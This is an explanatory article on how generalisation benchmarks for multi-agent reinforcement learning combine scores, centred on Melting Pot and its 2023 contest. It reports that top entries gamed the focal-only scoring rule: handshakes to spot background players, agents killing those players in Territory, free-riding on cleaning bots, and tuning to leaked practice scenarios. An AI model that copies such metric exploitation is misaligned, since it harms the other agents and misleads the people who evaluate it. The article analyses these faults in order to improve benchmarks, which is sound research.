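# Aggregate and worst-case scoring in generalisation benchmarks for multi-agent reinforcement learning

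## What these benchmarks measure and how they arrive at one score

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. An agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action based on what it has seen so far. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment. They may share a goal, compete outright, or have partly conflicting interests.

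A generalisation benchmark is a fixed set of tests that puts trained agents into situations they did not meet in training. For a single agent, a new situation usually means new physical surroundings. When there are several agents, each one's environment also includes the behaviour of the others, so a situation can be new because the others act differently. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, point out that a policy that works well against one set of co-players can become useless against another, even when the rules of the game stay the same. Their shorter introduction, *Melting Pot* (2021), gives the example of self-driving cars, which have to cope with both unfamiliar weather and unfamiliar drivers, and notes that researchers have studied the problem of unfamiliar drivers much less.

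In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), language models played a harvesting game in which apples regrow only while other apples remain nearby. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of eight models when all five players were copies of the same model. In a team of five different models, on the same maps and with the same hidden rules, its return dropped to the level of the others. Leaving apples to regrow had helped only while the other four players left them too. The comparison rests on three sampled configurations of the game, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

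### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot is a suite of such tests from DeepMind. The first version had 21 games and more than 80 test situations. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second, which has over 50 games and over 250 test situations. The suite's terms recur throughout the field. The *substrate* is the physical game world and its rules, without the other players. The *focal population* is the group of agents under test, and the *background population* is a set of pre-built co-players that the designers keep back for testing. A *scenario* combines a substrate with a background population and fixes the number of seats for each population.

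Developers have unlimited access to the substrate during training, but they cannot see the background population. They may train in the substrate however they like and may show agents their co-players' rewards and observations, though the agents do not receive this information in the test. The developers then submit a finished focal population. The evaluator draws players from it at random, fills the remaining seats with background players and runs the game.

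No agent learns during evaluation, but an agent can still respond to what it sees because its policy takes the whole history of the current episode as input. It can, for example, notice that a partner never contributes and act on that. The evaluator picks the focal players independently at random, so a group drawn from a population of specialised cleaners and eaters may contain no cleaner. Leibo and colleagues wanted the protocol to penalise such fixed divisions of labour.

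Scenarios also differ in whether the focal agents outnumber the background players (*resident mode*) or are outnumbered by them (*visitor mode*). Developers do not know in advance how many of their agents will play, just as a car maker does not know whether its cars will be a few of those on the road or most of them. The first version of the suite also had a universalisation mode, in which every player is a copy of one focal policy.

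The scheme also makes tests easier to create. Building a new physical environment takes about as much work as writing a new computer game, whereas designers can produce new co-players through further training. They specify a behaviour, train bots to produce it and check the bots over 10 to 30 episodes.

Clean Up, one of the substrates, shows how much the co-players matter. Seven players collect apples in an orchard, and each apple gives a reward of 1. Pollution steadily builds up in a nearby river, which slows the apples' growth and, past a threshold, stops it. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river and gets no direct reward for cleaning, so each player earns more if another player does it.

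In one visitor scenario, three focal players join four altruists, who spend much of their time cleaning and do not react if the visitors only eat. Any time the focal players spend cleaning is therefore wasted, and Agapiou and colleagues note that the scenario penalises populations that fail to recognise this. In one resident scenario, four focal players share the game with three free riders who collect apples and never clean, so the focal players have to do all the cleaning. A good solution is for all four to clean at the same time, so that apples grow faster than the free riders can eat them and some are left when the cleaners return. A population that has only learned to eat would do well in the visitor scenario but get almost no apples in the resident one.

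### From one episode to one number

The basic measurement is the *focal per-capita return*, the total reward of the focal agents divided by their number. Leibo and colleagues write it as

$$\bar{R}(f \mid \mathcal{M}, \mathbf{c}, g) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M})\big]$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a substrate with $N$ players, $f$ the focal population and $g$ the background population. The switch $c_i$ is 1 if player $i$ is focal and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the number of focal players. $R_i$ is player $i$'s expected total reward over an episode when all $N$ players follow the joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the random draw of policies from $f$ and $g$. (The report on the 2023 contest prints $m$ as the upper limit of the sum. That is a slip: it would leave out any focal player sitting in a later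 seat.)

If the four focal players in the free-rider scenario finish an episode with 50, 50, 50 and 10 apples, their per-capita return is 40. This score excludes apples collected by the free riders, the unfamiliar background players in this scenario, so it does not measure whether the focal players helped or harmed them. Agapiou and colleagues chose it partly because the obvious alternative, the total reward of all players, is always zero in zero-sum games. They suggest the background players' return, and how evenly it is spread, as secondary measures.

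A benchmark then has to combine many such returns into one score, and every step loses information. The contest that the Melting Pot team and partners ran in 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, is a useful example because the organisers published how they calculated scores. They announced on the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page that they would rank entries by average per-capita return across resident and visitor scenarios. The exact rule is in the instructions on AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest.

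Adding up a player's rewards over an episode removes the information about when they came. For example, an orchard that yields steadily can give the same total as one that yields heavily and then dies.

**Across focal players.** Four players with returns of 50, 50, 50 and 10 have the same mean as four with 40 each, so the mean can't distinguish a team that shares the cleaning from one that leaves it to a single member. Guo and colleagues too average returns over agents and then over sampled configurations, but they also track who cleans in their extended version of Clean Up. If $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the team's cleaning, the effective number of cleaners is $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, which is 5 when five agents contribute equally and 1 when one agent does everything. With nearly every model, this number fell from trial to trial. In the mixed team, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of its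 partners almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, so its mean looks good. But Claude's return was far below what it had earned among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most.

Returns are averaged across episodes, so a population that returns 40 every time gets the same mean as one that returns 80 in half the episodes and nothing in the other half. To allow for this variance, the contest organisers ran 4 episodes per scenario during development and 80 for the final evaluation. More episodes make the mean more precise, but it still doesn't show how much returns vary.

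The organisers rescaled each scenario's return so that the worst earlier baseline agent scored 0 and the best scored 1, then averaged the rescaled scores within each substrate. Suppose the population that only eats scores 1.0 with the altruists and 0 with the free riders. Its mean is 0.5, the same as that of a population scoring 0.5 in both. The mean therefore doesn't show which partners an agent can cope with, or whether it copes better as resident or as visitor.

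The final score was the mean of the four substrate scores. Unlike the earlier steps, this one combined scores from separate focal populations. Observations and actions can differ between substrates, so a policy does not carry over from one to another, and each team submitted a separate population for each substrate. The final score therefore describes a team's method of producing agents rather than any single agent.

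Each team could enter up to three submissions, and the organisers then ranked it by the best of them. Research papers tend to average across runs instead. Agapiou and colleagues, for example, trained each algorithm three times on every substrate and reported the mean of the three runs, which hides how often training fails.

### The distribution behind the mean

With $n_k$ scenarios in substrate $k$ and a rescaled score $s_{kj}$ in each, the contest score of one submission was

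$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}s_{kj}$$

The score is what a population would get on average if someone picked one of the four games at random and then picked one of that game's scenarios at random. The 22 scenarios that the organisers published for development included three for Allelopathic Harvest and nine for Clean Up, so each Allelopathic Harvest scenario counted for 1/12 of the score and each Clean Up scenario for 1/36. A flat mean over all 22 scenarios would have given each a weight of 1/22, and could rank the same two teams in the opposite order.

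Every mean over scenarios has weights of this kind, whether or not anyone writes them down. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, does write them down, defining average-case performance as

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

Here $M$ is the set of problems, $R(\pi,\mu)$ the result of system $\pi$ on problem $\mu$, and $p$ a probability distribution over the problems. The average is undefined without $p$.

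The contest organisers openly accepted this. They started from Legg and Hutter's informal definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which says that intelligence measures an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter formalise this as an agent's expected performance over environments. Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, and *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) gives more weight to the simpler ones. Equal weights are possible for a finite list of scenarios, but using them is still a choice.

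Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, adapt the idea. Informally, cooperative intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and many kinds of partner. Formally, it is the expected per-capita return of the populations that a training method $F$ produces:

$$CI(F) = \int \bar{R}(F(\mathcal{M}) \mid S)\, dP(S)$$

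with $P$ a distribution over scenarios $S$ that elicit cooperation. The two versions do not say quite the same thing. Social welfare, which the organisers take to be the summed return of all players, appears in the informal definition and is absent from the integral, where only focal returns count. It comes in through $P$ alone, because the organisers restricted themselves to scenarios in which an agent can reach its goals while promoting welfare. That an agent can do so does not mean that the highest-scoring agent will. The "wide range" gets lost in a similar way. An expectation can be high because an agent does acceptably everywhere or because it does superbly in a few places, and the top two teams of 2023 got there by the second route.

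In the first Melting Pot paper, Leibo and colleagues caution that a ranking of agents depends on how much each scenario contributes to the overall score. They call their own averaging a simple evaluation and say it is far from the only option.

### Three questions for a benchmark

Most evaluations of AI systems measure how well an agent performs on average. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes the usual practice as using the sample mean on a benchmark to estimate the mean response over some distribution of tasks. Research on unfamiliar partners uses averages too. For example, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports the highest mean performance across three environments, one of them a Melting Pot substrate. An average is appropriate when the weights on different situations roughly match how often the agent will meet them, and a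 good result in one situation can make up for a bad result in another.

Hernández-Orallo observes that a worst-case score is harder to inflate by doing well on many easy problems and poorly on the difficult ones. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) keep the Melting Pot protocol and its average, but also report an agent's lowest return across scenarios. They recommend using the lowest return where falling below some threshold is unacceptable, as in surgery. They also argue that training against a uniform mix of partners optimises performance for that mix only, and a developer seldom knows which partners an agent will meet after release. In the Clean Up example, the two populations that tied at 0.5 have different worst-case scores, since one of them scores 0 with the free riders.

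A reader can't tell from the mean or the minimum that the weaker of those two populations eats well and never cleans. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does a given set of tasks, from ability-oriented evaluation, which tries to establish what the system is able to do. For the contest, Trivedi and colleagues labelled each scenario with the demands it makes, such as defending against aggressors or adapting flexibly. They then inferred from the scores how well selected entries met each demand, which gave each of these entries a profile of its abilities. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) pursue such profiles for prosocial abilities. A developer can use a profile to see what to fix, but ranking the entries also requires deciding how much each ability should count.

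## How specialists won the 2023 Melting Pot contest

When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the 2023 contest, it wrote that agents would have to cooperate to reach a high per-capita return. The winning team used no machine learning and instead wrote a script of fixed rules for each of the four games. In one game, the rules made its agents hunt down the other players. The team's agents did very well in some games and very badly in others.

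### Four games and three rounds

More than 100 teams, with over 600 participants in total, competed for $10,000 in prizes. All of them knew the four substrates in advance. One was Clean Up, the seven-player game of apples and river pollution. Agapiou and colleagues give the rules of the other three.

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players eat berries from 348 plants, initially split evenly among red, green and blue. An unripe berry ripens in any time step with probability 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. A field of unripe plants therefore produces about 0.2 ripe berries per step when the colours are even, and about 0.6 when every plant is the same colour. Everyone gains if the players settle on one colour, but half of them get double reward for red berries and the other half for green. Replanting earns no reward, so each player would also rather leave it to others.

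In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, eight players collect green resources (cooperate) or red ones (defect) and then meet in pairs. As in the classic game, defecting brings a higher reward whatever the opponent does, yet two cooperators get more than two defectors. A player's move mixes cooperation and defection in proportion to the green and red resources it carries. Everyone starts with one resource of each colour, so a player that picks up two reds holds three reds and one green, and its move is three-quarters defection.

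Territory: Rooms puts nine players in separate rooms, where they claim walls by painting them. Claimed walls give a small reward over time. Players also have a zapping beam. Two hits destroy a wall permanently or remove a player for the rest of the episode. A removed player's walls become free to claim.

Trivedi and colleagues describe three rounds of testing:

| Round | Scenarios | Episodes | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
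|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalisation | 12 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During development, teams could read the code of the background players and submit two entries a day. In the practice round, which lasted ten days, they saw only their scores but could still change their agents. For the final, they had to choose from their existing submissions. (Eight weak submissions got only 20 episodes in the final, according to Tešić and colleagues.)

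The final ranking by mean normalised focal return did not depend on a few lucky episodes. The confidence intervals of the leading teams hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers dropped the best and worst quarter of episodes.

### How the winning scripts worked

AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023) allowed scripted agents, since participants could design agents however they liked as long as the agents did not connect to outside resources during evaluation. The winning team, Marlshmallows, watched its agents play, found where they lost reward and adjusted their scripts. Trivedi and colleagues think this worked because the games are fairly easy for a person to understand, and that trained agents might have had the advantage in more complex games.

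In Clean Up, the agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners, and the others in the line eat apples for the rest of the episode. One cleaner leaves for the orchard once it has seen at least two other players in the water within the past 20 steps, and the other leaves once it has seen at least three. Either cleaner also leaves after 20 steps in the water without seeing dirt. A cleaner goes back to cleaning after three steps on the grass without seeing an apple. Any agent that fails to reach the wall in time becomes an extra cleaner.

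These few rules work with different kinds of partners. The cleaners go off to eat when they see others already in the water, as happens among altruists, and carry on cleaning when they see nobody else there, as happens with free riders. Two cleaners are also just enough to trigger one of the bots in the public scenarios, which cleans whenever at least two others do (a stricter version waits for three). Because the agents divide the work after the episode has started, the random draw of focal players can't leave them without a cleaner, as it can with a population of fixed specialists.

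The Territory script depends on distinguishing focal agents from background players. Each agent starts with a fixed routine of turning and firing its paint beam. If a neighbour does not perform the same routine, the agent treats it as a background player. An agent can usually see only four of the eight other players at the start, so focal agents that meet later fire the paint beam as a greeting. A player that fires it more than eight times must be a background player, since no focal agent has more than eight others to greet. The contest allowed agents to communicate only through visible actions such as these.

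Once the agents know who is who, they claim any wall that is free or belongs to a background player. From step 70 they also break through walls to reach more. They chase background players, stay out of the line of fire, take advantage of the pause after an opponent's shot, and retreat when injured.

Other leading teams also used tricks to help their agents recognise teammates. Team rookie, which combined trained agents with some hand-written strategy, had its agents begin Territory by painting only the middle of the four surrounding walls. In Allelopathic Harvest, it planned to turn its players blue, an unpopular colour. Team monkey_king, which also wrote rules for every game, had its agents form a line in Clean Up by step 30, count their teammates and divide up roles based on the count.

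In Allelopathic Harvest, the winning agents go to the nearest ripe berry. If they see none, they turn the nearest plants of another colour red, and they zap any green player that comes within range. The team also submitted a version that preferred green. Pushing for a single colour speeds up ripening if enough other players want the same one, but the script, as Trivedi and colleagues describe it, never checks what the others are planting. In one public scenario, four visitors who prefer red join twelve players who all plant green, and the visitors do best by going along with the majority.

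The script for the prisoner's dilemma is the crudest. Its agents collect red resources if they see any and green ones otherwise, so they defect by default. After picking up two of a colour, they play the nearest available opponent. They do not recognise one another, so they also defect against their own side, and they keep no record of how anyone has behaved.

This lowers returns against partners who retaliate. Three of the six public scenarios for this game contain bots that cooperate until someone has defected on them a set number of times (between one and three), then defect for the rest of the episode. MeltingTeam, another leading entrant, found that always cooperating generally gave a higher mean focal return across scenarios than always defecting. The team thought it would be best to cooperate with focal players and defect against the rest, but could not find a good way to distinguish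 them using only the images. Monkey_king's script was designed to cooperate first and defect only after others had defected repeatedly.

### Strong in some games, weak in others

When Trivedi and colleagues broke the scores down by substrate, they found that the top two teams ranked highly because of a few games and severely underperformed in others. Consistent with this, the winner came last on the prisoner's dilemma in the ability profiles they inferred for eight entries. The winner was generally very good at visiting unfamiliar groups, defending itself and adapting. Team 11, which ranked far lower and was weak at almost everything else, did best on Allelopathic Harvest.

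Those two results should be read with some caution. All eight entries had low estimated ability in both games, including the winner, which ranked last in one, and team 11, which ranked first in the other. Each entry's estimates also rest on just 51 scenarios.

A team could score badly in one game because of a simple bug and still rank near the top, because a good score elsewhere made up for it. Team rookie mixed up the codes for red and blue, did not notice until the last day and did poorly on Allelopathic Harvest as a result. Yet it reported in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-motivation Collaboration* that it was in the top five overall and first on Clean Up at the time of writing.

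The mean allows this because a normalised score has no ceiling at 1. Here are three invented teams:

| Team | Clean Up | Territory | Harvest | Prisoner's dilemma | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 2.5 |

Team A has the highest mean score and wins, although it is barely better than the worst baseline in two of the four games. Team B matches or beats the best baseline in all four and comes second. If the organisers instead ranked the teams within each game and averaged the ranks, B would win, because A would get no extra credit for the size of its lead in Clean Up and Territory.

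Trivedi and colleagues similarly conclude that, in hindsight, ranking submissions on their scores in each substrate would have prevented teams from winning by excelling in only a few. The scoring rule that AIcrowd published already gave the games equal weight, but teams could still benefit from specialising because a very large win in one game could offset a collapse in another.

"Prevented" is also a little strong. If team C had not entered, A and B would each have two first places and two second places, and would tie. A specialist that leads in three games out of four could still win on ranks. Trivedi and colleagues do not report a ranking recomputed this way, so it remains open whether Marlshmallows would have lost.

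Specialising is a problem if the score is supposed to show that a method works across many situations, which was the contest's stated aim. But the populations for the four games were separate, so someone who needed agents for Territory could use the winner's population for that game and ignore the winner's poor record on the prisoner's dilemma.

### What happened to the other players

Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low ones. Trivedi and colleagues found this by comparing the two returns for the top 12 teams and watching videos of their agents. In one video of Territory, two focal agents work together to kill the only background player in their area, then divide the territory peacefully between themselves.

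The scoring rule makes this sensible. Suppose nine players have split the walls evenly, and eight of them are focal. If they remove the ninth and share its walls, each focal player's holding rises from 1/9 of the total to 1/8, a gain of 12.5%, and the score does not count the victim's loss. A lone focal player among eight background players could gain far more, in principle going from 1/9 of the walls to all of them. Such attacks can also shrink the total, because a destroyed wall gives no further reward to anyone.

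In two of the four public Territory scenarios, the background players do nothing. In one of these, a single focal agent visits eight such players, which Agapiou and colleagues describe as a benign situation that the agent can take advantage of for a very high reward. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent understands the game, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a high return in this contest required cooperation.

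A milder case comes from Clean Up. Focal agents line up to identify one another and start cleaning, which prompts the background players to join in. The focal agents then stop cleaning and eat apples for the rest of the episode. Trivedi and colleagues say this outcome is not necessarily antisocial, and the background players do get a working orchard, but the focal agents' score depends on the background players doing the cleaning.

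The organisers found the problem particularly severe among hard-coded policies. They had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not allowed for hand-written agents. The assumption made some sense because nothing in the images labels a player as focal. But a person who has read the rules knows that the score depends on this distinction, and can write a handshake to detect which players are focal.

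Some teams also trained their agents to be aggressive. In Territory, Team Tess-v1 gave its agents a training reward of 1 for killing another player and 0.75 for capturing a wall, and MeltingTeam rewarded its agents for zapping others. These teams had worked out that aggression raised scores, so a ban on scripts would not have removed the incentive.

As a remedy, Trivedi and colleagues propose judging entries on several measures of social welfare. One is the background players' return, but the raw figure can mislead. In Territory, for example, a bot that does nothing claims no walls, so its return is zero whether or not anyone kills it. It is more useful to compare the background players' return with what the same players earn alongside other focal populations.

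### Which of these faults a different aggregate could cure

The organisers describe three faults: uneven performance across games, tuning to familiar scenarios, and a score that counts only the focal players. These need different fixes, but they are easy to confuse because the winning entry can be criticised for all three and people tend to call each of them overfitting.

The four substrate scores show when a team performs unevenly across games, but their mean hides it. Ranking teams on each substrate, capping each score, or taking each team's worst game into account would reduce the reward for specialising. The organisers could apply any of these methods to the 2023 results without running more episodes.

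Tuning to familiar scenarios is harder to fix. The organisers suspected that their final scenarios were more similar to the public ones than they had intended. They had built the final set from the same distribution as the public one, varying features such as the number of focal players and the mix of bots. AIcrowd's page told teams to expect a practice round with scenarios from the same distribution as the final ones, but Trivedi and colleagues report that all 12 practice scenarios came from the final 51. Teams therefore had ten days, at two submissions a day, to improve their scores on nearly a quarter of the final test.

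It is unclear how much this inflated the results. Eight teams beat the best baseline in each round, which could be because the final scenarios were largely predictable or because those teams built agents that generalise well. The counts alone also don't show whether the same eight teams did so each time.

No aggregate score can show whether agents will cope with new kinds of partner, because tuning may already have raised the scores it combines. If a team tuned its agents equally well to the familiar partners in all four games, it would do well on the mean, on ranks and on the worst case, but its agents might still fail with a new kind of partner. Only scenarios that differ more from the public ones would expose that weakness, and choosing them is a matter of test design.

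Counting only the focal players is a fault in what the contest measured. Under almost any reasonable aggregate, raising a team's score in one scenario, with everything else unchanged, never lowers its overall result. So if killing a background player raises the focal return, it cannot worsen the team's mean, median, minimum or average rank. Ranking by substrate might even have preserved the advantage of the winner's Territory script, since a team that removes every background player from the map can still come first in that game.

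To penalise such behaviour, the organisers would have had to include the background players' return, or some other measure of welfare, in the score and use scenarios that reward cooperation. Tešić and colleagues later reanalysed the results and found that the top entries did best in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, and that some lower-scoring entries cooperated better.

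## Choosing the scenarios, and the weights that choice implies

Designers settle part of the ranking before anyone submits an agent, because each scenario they add to a list takes weight away from the others. In the 2023 contest, the 22 public scenarios were spread unevenly over the four games:

| Game | Public scenarios | Weight in a mean over scenarios | Weight in a mean over games |
|---|---|---|---|
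| Clean Up | 9 | 41% | 25% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 27% | 25% |
| Territory | 4 | 18% | 25% |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 3 | 14% | 25% |

Suppose a specialist scores 1.5 in each of the 9 Clean Up scenarios and 0.6 in each of the 13 scenarios from the other three games, while a generalist scores 0.9 everywhere. The specialist beats the generalist on a mean over scenarios, with (9 × 1.5 + 13 × 0.6) / 22 = 0.97, but loses on a mean over games, with (1.5 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.83.

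More generally, the specialist scores 0.6 + 0.9*w*, where *w* is Clean Up's share of the weight, and wins whenever *w* is above one third. With 13 scenarios across the other games, the generalist has the higher mean over scenarios if Clean Up has six scenarios, and the specialist does if it has seven. A designer could therefore change the winner by adding one more bot to a game because that bot is easy to build.

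### Which rule the contest used

The contest averaged within each game first, and AIcrowd gives the uneven scenario counts as the reason.

It is less clear how the organisers divided the 51 held-out scenarios among the four games. Trivedi and colleagues list the public scenarios by game but give only a total for the held-out ones. The split can't have been equal, because 51 is not divisible by four. The software's release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, mention a contest scenario called clean_up_20. The public Clean Up scenarios are numbered 0 to 8, so if the numbering has no gaps, at least 12 of the 51 were Clean Up scenarios. A later release added the contest results, which should allow an exact count.

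Averaging by game does not correct imbalances within a game. Five of the nine public Clean Up scenarios feature reciprocators, bots that clean if others do, and only one features free riders. Five ninths of an agent's Clean Up score therefore depends on how it handles reciprocators. Visitor scenarios make up 12 of the 22 scenarios and carry 57% of the total weight when each game counts equally, which favours entries that are better as visitors than as residents.

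The release notes also report that two of the contest's Territory scenarios were identical. If Territory had ten held-out scenarios including the copy, the duplicated scenario would count for a fifth of the game's score instead of a ninth. Some ranking methods are clone-invariant, meaning that copies don't affect them, but a mean is not.

### Partners that need different responses

Scenarios can also duplicate each other without being identical. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response both to a bot that always cooperates and to one that always defects. A test set containing both bots looks varied but rewards the same behaviour twice, whereas bots that retaliate require a different response.

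*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) chooses test partners with this problem in mind. It is a toolkit for zero-shot coordination, in which an agent has to work with partners it has never met and all players share the same goal. Its main test game is Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and serve soup together in a small kitchen.

They begin by creating partners with different habits. Each candidate partner gets the reward

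$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(s,\mathbf{a}) = r + \phi(s,\mathbf{a})^{\top}\mathbf{w}$$

where $s$ is the state of the game, $\mathbf{a}$ the players' actions and $r$ the game's own reward. The vector $\phi$ records which events from a prepared list have just happened, such as a cook picking up a plate, and $\mathbf{w}$ sets a bonus or penalty for each event. Wang and colleagues limit the size of the weights and the number of events that carry one, which rules out very strange behaviour. They keep $r$ in the sum so that partners don't sabotage the task.

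For each randomly drawn $\mathbf{w}$, they train two players together. One receives $r_{\mathbf{w}}$ and develops the habit. The other receives only $r$ and learns to do as well as it can alongside the first. This second player only approximates the best response, since ordinary training may miss a better reply.

Many of the candidates can end up needing much the same response, so the next step is to select a varied subset. For each best response $i$, Wang and colleagues count how often each listed event occurs when it plays with its partner. This gives a vector $\theta_i$, and the similarity of two best responses is the dot product $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$. The best-response diversity of a subset $S$ is then the determinant of its similarity matrix:

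$$\text{BR-Div}(S) = \det(K_S)$$

The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. It is zero if one vector is a combination of the others, and it grows as they point in more different directions. For two vectors of length 1, it is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10 if their similarity is 0.95, and 0.96 if their similarity is 0.2. The toolkit repeatedly samples subsets, favouring those with higher determinants, and keeps the best one it finds. It then adds earlier, less trained versions of the chosen partners so that the test also covers weaker partners. The best response earns about half as much with these earlier versions.

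The number of events limits how many partners the method can select, because the determinant is always zero for a subset with more members than there are events. With raw counts, a best response that does more of everything has a longer vector, which raises the determinant without adding a new kind of behaviour. Scaling all the vectors to the same length avoids this.

Wang and colleagues found that selecting on best responses gave more varied best responses than selecting on the partners' own behaviour. That is close to true by construction, because the method maximises the quantity they measured. Their comparison with human partners is better evidence. They ranked five training methods in two kitchens, first with people and then with different sets of artificial partners:

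| Test partners | Rank correlation with people, Coordination Ring | Rank correlation with people, Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Models that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the method HSP ranked first with people and fourth with the self-play partners, while the ranks were reversed for the method COLE. A designer who had used only self-play partners there would have wrongly recommended COLE. Five methods in two kitchens is a small sample, though, and in Coordination Ring ZSC-Eval did no better than the imitation models.

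The mix of skill levels among the test partners matters too. When Wang and colleagues split their partners at the median skill, the methods they tested did worse with the more expert half, relative to what a best response would earn. A set with more experts would therefore produce lower scores and favour methods that cope well with experts.

A scenario in which all the methods score about the same shrinks the gaps between their overall means but barely changes their ranking, whatever its weight. In two commonly used kitchens, for example, the scores were too close to tell the methods apart. The differences grew when Wang and colleagues used kitchens that required more interaction between the cooks, or added more recipes.

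The main limitation is that people have to write the list of events, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to make complete. The method doesn't specifically search for habits that the list leaves out. Overcooked is also fully cooperative, whereas in a game like Territory the best response to a passive neighbour may be to take its walls. A set of partners with varied best responses could therefore still reward exploitation.

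### How far held-out scenarios should differ from public ones

The contest drew its held-out scenarios from the same distribution as the public ones. This is a reasonable way to check whether agents have merely memorised particular partners, but it can't test them on new kinds of partner.

Other contests change more than the co-players. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Suárez, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the tasks, maps and opponents were all new to the agents. The best entry scored four times as high as the organisers' baseline. Changing all three makes the test of generalisation harder, but if an agent fails, the score alone doesn't show which change caused the failure.

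For this reason, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the changes in a benchmark are controlled, comparable and diagnostic, not just varied. In Clean Up, a designer could start with the public bots in different numbers, then retrain bots of the same types, then add a type with no public version, and only then change the map. Separate averages for each step would show where an agent starts to fail. An agent that copes with retrained reciprocators but fails with the first unfamiliar type has probably learned responses specific to the known types.

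Held-out scenarios also become less useful once teams receive scores on them. In the contest's ten-day practice round, a team could make up to 20 scored submissions. Suppose it submits 20 variants that are equally good over all possible scenarios, but whose scores on the 12 practice scenarios vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant will look about 0.09 better than it is.

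That advantage would disappear if the final used only new scenarios, but the 12 practice scenarios, three per game, were also among the final 51. With equal weight for each game, they accounted for at least 23.5% of the final score, and more if the games had very different numbers of scenarios. In a game with only six held-out scenarios, they would account for half of that game's score. At least 0.02 of the random variants' advantage would therefore carry over into the final score. That is small, but real teams can gain more because they learn from each score. The simplest remedy is to keep practice scenarios out of the final. Showing teams a single rounded average, without scores for each game, also gives them less to tune against.

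The 2024 Concordia Contest for agents built on language models provides some evidence that scores drop between development and final evaluation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes the contest's five text-based games, which include haggling over prices and deciding whether to strike. For the final evaluation, the organisers changed the games' time, place and number of players and brought in new co-players. Several entrants reported that their agents had scored markedly higher during development, and Smith and colleagues say overfitting may be the cause.

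The evidence for overfitting is informal. The final scenarios may simply have been harder, because some included co-players who were not inclined to cooperate, whereas the development scenarios used cooperative populations.

A designer can estimate the effects of harder scenarios and overfitting separately by taking an agent that nobody has tuned to the public scenarios and running it on both sets. If its score drops from 0.50 to 0.45 while an entry's score drops from 0.70 to 0.50, about 0.05 of the entry's loss is due to harder scenarios and the other 0.15 suggests overfitting. This assumes that the harder scenarios affect both agents equally, so it is better to use several untuned agents.

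### Weights by game, by expected use or by demand

Giving each game equal weight is easy to explain and stops the number of scenarios from deciding how much a game counts. It also makes the score depend slightly more on individual scenarios in the smaller games. With scenario weights as the $s_i$, the formula for the effective number of cleaners, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, gives the effective number of scenarios. For the 22 public scenarios, this is 22 under a plain mean and 18.6 when each game counts equally, which is a small drop. The bigger problem is that the weights still depend on which games are chosen. If the organisers had added a second version of Clean Up as a fifth game, the two versions would have had two fifths of the weight.

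If the agents have a known use, the weights can instead match how often they will meet each situation. Suppose one agent scores 1.0 with reciprocators and 0 with free riders, while another scores 0.9 with both. The first has the higher weighted average if fewer than 10% of partners are free riders, so a rough estimate of that share may be enough to choose between the two agents.

The estimate can go out of date because partners may respond to the agent. If free riders do well alongside the first agent, more people may start to free-ride. Smith and colleagues take a similar concern from evolutionary game theory, and their resident scenarios partly test whether non-cooperative strategies could spread among the agents under test. Wang and colleagues avoid estimating frequencies and assume that an agent is equally likely to meet any of its potential partners, which is a sensible default without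 data but still an assumption about how the agent will be used.

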